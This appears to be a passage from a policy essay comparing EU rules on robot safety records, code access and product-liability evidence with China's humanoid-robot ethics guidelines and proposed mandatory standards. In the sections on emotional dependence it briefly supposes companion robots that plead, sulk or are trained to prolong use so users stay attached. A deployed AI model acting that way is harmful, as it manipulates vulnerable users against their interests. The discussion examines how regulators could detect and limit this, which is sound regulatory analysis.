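The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that the term covers only robots that keep learning after they are sold, which would exempt most of today's learned detectors from the one-year record because their weights are fixed. A regulator could reply that these detectors need a record just as much, because their logic came from training and not from a programmer. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the manufacturer's is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term. The Commission could settle the question when it adds the new AI requirements.

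Both records also exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the safety requirements, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This could be read as limiting only the manufacturer's duty, which would leave a court free to order disclosure of a record that happens to exist, or as banning every other use. The stricter reading would protect workers from employers using safety records to measure how fast they work, but it would also keep the most useful evidence from a worker injured by the robot. A better rule would prohibit using the records to supervise staff and expressly allow their use after an injury.

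### When authorities may see the code

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both give national authorities access to source code, but under different conditions. The European Commission's *Article 74* contains the AI Act's provision on access.

| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for access to source code | A reasoned request; the code is necessary to check the requirements; tests and audits have failed to settle the matter | A reasoned request; the code is necessary to check the requirements |
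| Training and test data | Full access, where relevant and necessary | No specific right, but manufacturers must supply information needed to show conformity |
| Learned weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect what they obtain | No special rule in the article on code |

Under the AI Act, an authority has to start with the documents, the data and its own tests. For instance, it could test a surgical robot's detector remotely with altered pictures. It can ask for the code only if these steps prove insufficient. This rule spares companies needless requests, but with a fault like the one Barr alleged in the Camry, which ordinary tests would rarely trigger, it mainly causes delay.

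Moving machinery out of the AI Act thus made a robot's code slightly easier to obtain and its training data harder. It did not change access to the robot's weights, because the European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that is "understandable to humans", which plainly excludes a file of several billion numbers. The definition also covers only the "currently installed version". If a company updates a robot after an accident, the version log will show what was running before, but the company could argue that it need not produce the old code. Manufacturers must keep the technical file for at least ten years after the sale, which is a good answer to that argument if the file contains the old code.

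Under both laws, the authority requests code to check whether a product meets the requirements. The Parliament had wanted access for anyone investigating an accident. An authority would still have an obvious reason to check a robot that had injured somebody, but it may stop once it has established a breach, without working out whether the breach caused the injury. Neither law sets up an accident investigator like the NTSB or gives the injured person the code.

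### Evidence in court

An injured person can use the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces the 1985 directive, which still governs products marketed before 9 December 2026. The new directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December", so neither directive covered products marketed on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law.

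The new directive makes clear that software is a product. A company that supplies a defective navigation program can therefore be liable along with the manufacturer that built it into a robot. If the defect came from a later update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety.

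The directive excludes free and open-source software that volunteers develop outside a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024) also includes the legislators' explanation that source code by itself is not a product. A university group could therefore publish a watchdog program for robots without taking on liability under the directive. A company that sold a robot containing the program would still be liable for any defect in it.

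As under the old directive, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but two articles make this easier. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a manufacturer might have to supply a readable replay instead of unlabelled numbers.

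Article 10 then tells the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both, whichever the claimant shows to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

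Judge Bloom found too little evidence of intent in the Benavides case against Tesla. Article 10 does not mention intent, so in a similar European case, a company that held a file and failed to produce it would face the article's presumption even if the failure came only from a careless search.

The presumption may not apply if a company deletes its logs after a month or never makes any, because failing to keep a log is not clearly a failure to disclose it. The claimant could argue that a missing log violates the Machinery Regulation, and that violating a safety rule also leads to a presumption of defect. The company would reply, probably correctly, that the log could not have prevented the injury. The directive would be stronger if courts also had to presume a defect whenever a legally required record was missing.

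Courts have not yet had a chance to apply these articles. The directive requires member states to publish the final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database. This database should show how often claimants get the evidence they ask for.

### The withdrawn AI liability directive

A manufacturer's liability under the directive does not depend on fault, but people can also sue whoever was careless with a robot, such as the company that operated it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over damage from AI, according to the Council of the European Union. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so.

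Without it, someone who sues an operator depends on the evidence rules of the country where the accident happened. A worker may be able to get a robot's log from her employer before a trial in one member state but not in another.

### A warehouse robot injures a worker

Suppose a company buys a new mobile robot in March 2027. On 1 June 2028 the robot's learned detector fails to recognise a worker crouching beside a shelf. The safety function that depends on the detector therefore does not stop the robot, which breaks her leg. The worker, the manufacturer and the authority would have the following sources of evidence.

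| Record | Must it exist? | How long? | Who can demand it, and how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions and versions of the safety software | Yes | Five years after each upload | The national authority, by a reasoned request |
| Safety-related decisions | Yes, if the robot counts as self-evolving | One year, here until 1 June 2029 | The national authority, by a reasoned request |
| Source code or programming logic in the technical file | Where relevant | At least ten years after the sale, here until March 2037 | The national authority, if it needs the code to check compliance |
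| AI event log modelled on the AI Act | No, because the new requirements need not apply until August 2028 | Probably at least six months, for later robots | Depends on the Commission's rules |
| Other evidence that the manufacturer holds, such as camera images | No | No fixed period | The worker, through a court, once her claim is plausible |
| The employer's own footage and fleet data | Not under these laws | No fixed period | The worker, under national law |

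The worker has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. If she knew all this at once, she has until June 2031. She must also sue within ten years of the robot going on the market. But the decision record may disappear in June 2029, two years before her deadline, and she cannot use Article 9 until she has started court proceedings, unless national law lets her ask sooner. Her lawyer should write to the manufacturer and the employer within days, asking them to preserve everything, and report the accident to the authority.

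She may not need the log to win. A robot that drives into a stationary person during normal work looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court could presume a defect. The manufacturer would then want the log more than she did, perhaps to show that the employer had switched off a scanner or that she had stepped out suddenly. If the employer was partly at fault, the manufacturer would still owe her the full amount but could try to recover some of it from the employer. If she was partly at fault, the court could reduce her compensation. The rule gives manufacturers a commercial reason to record more than the law requires.

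If the robot comes from outside the EU, the worker can sue the importer instead of the manufacturer. But the importer has to disclose only evidence at its own disposal, and the logs may be on the manufacturer's servers, so she may have to sue both.

If the employer had bought the same robot in November 2026, none of the new rules would apply to it, even if the accident happened in 2030. The injured worker would have to prove the defect under the 1985 directive, which does not contain the new rights to disclosure.

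### Robots outside the rules

The Machinery Regulation excludes machines designed for military or police purposes, those that laboratories use temporarily for research, and road vehicles with their own approval rules. It also excludes household appliances covered by other EU directives on electrical and radio equipment, which clearly include robot vacuum cleaners. A manufacturer might classify a humanoid that folds laundry and helps an old man out of his chair as an appliance, while a regulator might classify it as machinery. If it counts as an appliance, the regulation does not require it to keep any records.

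A robot can also be machinery without containing high-risk AI. Since the omnibus, an AI system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union lists convenience, automation and better performance as purposes that do not count. If a warehouse robot has a certified laser scanner to stop it and a learned model to choose its route, the scanner performs the safety function. The high-risk rules would not require a log of the model's choices, even if it sent the robot round a blind corner at full speed.

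The Product Liability Directive covers all movable goods, so it has no such limits. If a domestic robot drops a man, his family can demand the manufacturer's evidence, but the law may not have required the robot to record any.

### The arguments of manufacturers and consumers

Manufacturers benefit most from the change in how the law treats machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says the change is meant to avoid overlaps between the two regulations. A robot maker subject to both would have had to document the same detector twice and follow unfinished standards. The EU's governments also wanted guidance that "minimises compliance burden", as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports. Reducing this burden is a good argument for having one set of rules, especially for small companies without legal departments.

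It is a weaker argument against keeping records. Suppose a robot writes 100 bytes about its safety decisions ten times a second, and works 16 hours a day for 300 days a year:

100 bytes × 10 × 3,600 seconds × 16 hours × 300 days = 17.3 GB

A full year of decisions, without camera images, would fit on a cheap memory card.

The case for consumers starts from the fact that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out. The law firm CMS reports that many respondents to the public consultation before the directive saw the burden of proof as an obstacle. Disclosure and presumptions address this directly by making missing evidence count against the party that could have kept it.

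A manufacturer can object that an honest company may lose a file, and that a claimant with a weak case could use the threat of a presumption to pressure it into settling. The directive limits this risk by requiring a plausible claim and a proportionate request, and by letting the company rebut the presumption with other evidence. Small manufacturers would still face legal costs in cases they win.

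The postponement is harder to defend for logs than for the rest of the AI Act. A company needs a technical standard to know how accurate a detector must be or how to test it for bias, but even without a standard, it can keep the data its robot already collects when somebody gets hurt.

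## China's ethics rules and planned standards for humanoid robots

China is planning standards specifically for humanoid robots, whereas the EU's rules on robot records are spread over three general laws. Chinese organisations published voluntary guidelines for humanoids in July 2024, and on 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing nine mandatory national standards. Manufacturers must meet a mandatory standard to sell a product in China, so these would bind robot makers, unlike any charter. None of the nine has a finished text yet, and their requirements may change.

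| Date | Document | Issued by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Governance guidelines for humanoids | Five Shanghai organisations | Voluntary |
| February 2026 | Standards framework | A technical committee of MIIT | A plan of which standards to write |
| August 2026 | Draft guideline on the standards system | MIIT | Comments closed on 23 September |
| 30 November 2026 | Ethics guidelines for research and development | Ministry of Science and Technology | For researchers' reference |
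| 2 December 2026 | Nine mandatory standards | MIIT | Proposals, open for comment from 3 to 9 December |

### From the Shanghai guidelines to a national framework

A group that included Shanghai's law society and an AI industry association drafted guidelines for humanoid robots and published them at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Under the guidelines, makers should guarantee that humanoids "do not threaten human security" and "effectively safeguard human dignity", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Laws of Robotics* (2024). They should also set up risk warnings and emergency responses, and train users to operate the robots ethically and lawfully. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* (2024) described them as the first governance rules for humanoids.

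The SCMP headline recalls Asimov, but the article describes duties for makers, as in the British principles of 2010. The ban on threatening people resembles the first half of the First Law. Most robotics charters have similar clauses, so the resemblance is not good evidence that the Shanghai drafters started from Asimov.

MIIT set up a technical committee on humanoids in December 2025. On 28 February 2026 the committee released a framework that sorts future standards into six groups, from limbs and components to safety and ethics (CCTV News, *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布*, 2026). More than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped develop it, according to CGTN, a state broadcaster. Industry experts told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the framework would speed up development and cut production costs (*China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics*, 2026).

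In June the committee launched a registration platform and a standard for managing each robot from manufacture to scrapping. The standard gives every humanoid a permanent 29-character identity code and requires every humanoid sold or used in China to be on file in a product information system. Repairers need authorisation to replace a key part, and must link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) reports that the platform had given codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. The system is similar to the register that the British group suggested in 2010 and the European Parliament requested in 2017.

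MIIT's August draft set a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. It called for common rules on robot identifiers and for standards on ethics and social impact, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### The ethics guidelines of November 2026

An AI subcommittee of China's national committee on science and technology ethics drafted the November guidelines. People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026) reports that they are for research institutions and researchers to consult, which makes them soft law. They cover intelligent robots in general and have five principles:

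1. **People first.** Robots must not harm human life, and should serve human well-being.
2. **Safety and control.** Humans must be able to intervene in a robot's decisions and have final control. Developers should match their precautions to the possible harm.
3. **Privacy.** Robots should collect only the data they need.
4. **Fairness.** The technology should be open to everyone.
5. **Responsibility.** It should be possible to trace failures to whoever is responsible.

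The first principle combines a duty not to harm with a duty to do good. Read literally, its ban on harming "life" is narrower than Asimov's ban on injury, since a broken wrist is seldom life-threatening, but the safety principle presumably covers lesser injuries.

Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) lists the more detailed requirements. A robot should carry an obvious mark of what it is, and must not hide that it is not human or imitate a person so closely that people mistake it for one. Developers should design the robot so that a human can take control and pause, adjust or stop it. If a robot keeps learning, they should also limit what it may decide alone and specify when a human must confirm a decision.

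Developers of robots for children, old people and disabled people should carry out a separate risk assessment and guard against over-reliance and emotional manipulation. For long-term companions, they should assess how hard it would be for a user to stop using the robot, and provide a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. This last rule addresses the British group's worry that manufacturers would exploit a lonely person's attachment to a companion, but it is more specific because it applies to a decision that engineers make and often write down.

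Supporters argue that robots need stricter treatment than other AI. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the guidelines, says in Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026) that engineers can sometimes reverse a software error, but a robot may make a physical mistake that nobody can undo. Li Tao of Nankai University reads the first principle as putting human safety before technical efficiency when the two conflict, and argues that overseers must be able to understand, judge and intervene in practice. Gao Xuesong, a researcher at a computing laboratory, defends the identity mark, arguing that people need to know something is a robot to decide how to deal with it.

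The guidelines also require a new risk assessment after a major update, a new function or a change of setting, and a further ethics review if necessary. The European Parliament's 2017 licence for designers had no such rule. Gong wants developers to make their work traceable and auditable, which would let an ethics committee check it.

### What the nine proposals cover

MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments on proposed projects to write or revise nine mandatory national standards. People who object have seven days to email a form to the ministry, compared with 30 days for the August draft. A week is short even for deciding whether to start the projects, because the choice of subjects will shape the later texts.

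The subjects are listed by Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*: ethics, electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of whole machines. The ethics standard has attracted the most attention. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) describes these planned requirements:

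- The robot continually indicates that it is a robot while it is switched on.
- The user actively confirms any intimate physical contact.
- One control switches off the robot's emotional mode.
- The robot limits "excessive" emotional companionship and does not induce emotional dependence.
- The robot has a unique identity code that nobody can alter.
- Data collection needs informed consent, and protection starts automatically in private settings.
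- The maker encrypts biometric data, stored data are deleted within set times, and a scrapped robot's data are destroyed for good.

The ministry's main reason is that humanoids are moving into home care, nursing and childcare without uniform binding rules on ethics. According to Stan, it also argues that current standards don't address distinctive features of humanoids, such as human-like interaction and simulated emotion. Rules for factory arms can require a fence to keep people away, which isn't possible for a care robot that has to touch the people it looks after.

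Xinhua's report does not describe the scope of the data-recording standard. The standard's drafters will have to settle questions that the 2022 draft for an ethical black box left open, such as which fields are compulsory and how to record the version of the learned weights.

### Disclosure, consent and the emotion switch

An inspector could check constant disclosure fairly easily once the standard specified a form, such as a chest light of a given size. Showing that the disclosure works would be harder. A user may stop noticing the light after a week, and a person with dementia may never understand it. The light also may not prevent users from becoming attached to the robot.

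A requirement for consent to intimate contact depends on what counts as intimate. A hug from a companion robot probably does, and lifting a patient out of the bath might too. If the robot had to ask before every lift, a carer might press "yes" from habit, and a patient who was slipping would have no time to answer. A practical standard could let patients agree to routine care in advance and withdraw that agreement at any time, while allowing the robot to act without consent to prevent a fall.

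The emotion switch could be harder to build into a robot that runs on a single learned model than into one with hand-written rules. With hand-written rules, programmers could put affectionate phrases in one part of the program and disable it. A learned model may have no separate emotional part, so the switch might only add an instruction to speak neutrally, which the model could follow imperfectly. To check the switch, testers would have to hold the same conversations with the mode on and off and compare the robot's answers, tone of voice and gestures.

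Somebody must also decide who may turn off a robot's emotional mode. If a daughter turns it off on the robot her mother talks to every evening, she may be protecting her mother from manipulation, but the mother could feel that she has lost a companion. Because of this risk, developers should assess how hard it would be for users to leave, according to the November guidelines. Turning the mode off with one press is good protection against a robot that keeps its user from leaving, and a gradual option would suit users who want to stop without a shock.

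### Measuring emotional dependence

On 30 June 2026, the Chinese robot maker UBTech unveiled the U1, a series of lifelike humanoids priced from 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). UBTech describes them as emotional companions that are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reported more than 13,000 advance orders, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025. Days after the launch, two industry bodies issued an initiative to guide the development of such robots.

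The U1's language model recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy, according to the same report. A robot could use this ability to notice that its user is distressed and suggest calling a friend, but it could also use it to choose the most effective moment to plead with the user to stay.

China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, contain the kind of measurable criteria an inspector would normally want. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people and require a robot to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90 per cent of the time, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A tester can measure both in a laboratory, but emotional dependence is harder to assess that way because it is a condition of the user and may take months to develop.

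The wording of the rule will determine what inspectors have to measure. Xinhua describes a ban on inducing dependence, while The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) describes a proposal to prevent it. A company could comply with a ban on inducing dependence even if some users became dependent, because the ban concerns what the robot does. A duty to prevent dependence would make the company responsible for the outcome, including for users who were already isolated when they bought the robot.

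Inspectors could test for inducement with scripted conversations. A tester might tell the robot 100 times that he is going out to meet friends, and count how often it pleads, sulks or offers a reward for staying. The standard could set a maximum number of such responses, much as the movement standard recommends a top speed. The test would catch crude manipulation but could miss a robot that is more agreeable than anyone else in the user's life.

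Under the November guidelines, developers may not optimise for attachment or hours of use, so an inspector could also examine what the company trained the robot to do. Training records might show that engineers rewarded the model for longer conversations. But rewarding "customer satisfaction" could have a similar effect if attached customers give higher ratings. The inspector would need to see how the company calculated satisfaction and whether it chose to keep the versions that people used most.

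To measure dependence itself, researchers would have to study users, ideally in a trial that assigns the emotional mode at random. Comparing U1 owners with other people would not be enough, because lonely people may be more likely to buy a companion. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 of 200 users with the mode on become dependent by some agreed questionnaire, against 5 of 200 with it off. That gap of 3.5 percentage points could be due to chance. The trial would need about 500 people in each group to detect a real difference of that size reliably.

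Such a trial is too slow and expensive to run for every new model, but regulators could commission one to find out which behaviours cause dependence, then ban them. They would still have to decide what counts as harm, and hours of use alone would not settle that. A widower who talks to a robot every night may be better off than he was in silence, but one who also stops answering his children's calls probably is not.

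### Deleting data and tracing responsibility

The ethics standard would require both deleting data and tracing responsibility, two requirements that also conflicted in the European Parliament's 2017 charter. The identity code solves only part of the problem, because investigators can use it to identify the robot and its maker but not to find out what the robot did.

Suppose the standard limits the storage of records to 30 days. A care robot grips an old man's wrist too hard on 1 March, and on 10 April an X-ray shows a fracture. The robot's identification code leads his family to the manufacturer, but the record of the grip was deleted at the end of March. The limit would weaken claims about emotional dependence even more, because the evidence for them is a pattern over months of conversations. Keeping daily totals of use and of attempts to end a conversation would preserve some of that pattern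 without storing what anyone said.

Another gap is that the June standard already calls for a complete wipe of a robot's data before recycling. A care home that scrapped a robot soon after an accident could therefore destroy the evidence while following the rules. A simple remedy would be for the registration platform to block a robot's recycling while an injury report is open. The drafters would also need to give this hold priority over the deletion limits and include the same exception in the standards on ethics, personal data and recording.

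### Manufacturers as drafters

UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard, according to Stan. Manufacturers also hold senior positions on MIIT's technical committee. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names Xie Shaofeng of the ministry as chairman, with Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot among the deputy chairs.

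Involving manufacturers makes sense because they know what their machines can do and which tests are practical. E Lei, whose robotics centre led the drafting of the movement standard, told Beijing Daily that its figures came from repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. E described the figures as minimum requirements and argued that early standards can guide a young industry without forcing everyone to use the same technology.

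That method works better for setting a walking speed than for limiting companionship. UBTech has thousands of orders for a product whose appeal depends on emotional interaction, so it has a commercial interest in how the standard defines "excessive". Large companies might also favour expensive tests that a start-up could not afford. Carers, psychologists and people who have used companion robots should help set the threshold, and the ministry could publish each company's comments so that outsiders can see which limits the company tried to change.

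### Who may see the records

Xie argues that it is hard to tell whether an accident resulted from misuse or a defect without a trustworthy, real-time chain of data. Given the Tesla and Cruise cases, a record that the manufacturer cannot withhold looks like a considerable improvement.

The risk to privacy depends on what the chain contains. A live feed from a care robot would show officials who visits a household, what people say and when they undress, while a list of models, repairs and software versions would reveal little. Xinhua's account of the platform mentions codes, filings and repairs, but not recordings from inside homes. The data-recording standard could keep such recordings off the platform by keeping the action history encrypted in the robot until an investigator gives a specific reason to open it.

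MIIT also has a stake in the industry's success. In June 2026 it started a programme with the state assets regulator to get humanoids into regular work and build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. An accident that revealed a common defect could set that programme back, so a separate investigator with its own right to the records would be more credible than the ministry. The requirements that Xinhua lists do not give an injured user a right to see the record. Unless Chinese law provides that right elsewhere, the old man with the broken wrist would have to rely on the manufacturer or an official to open it.
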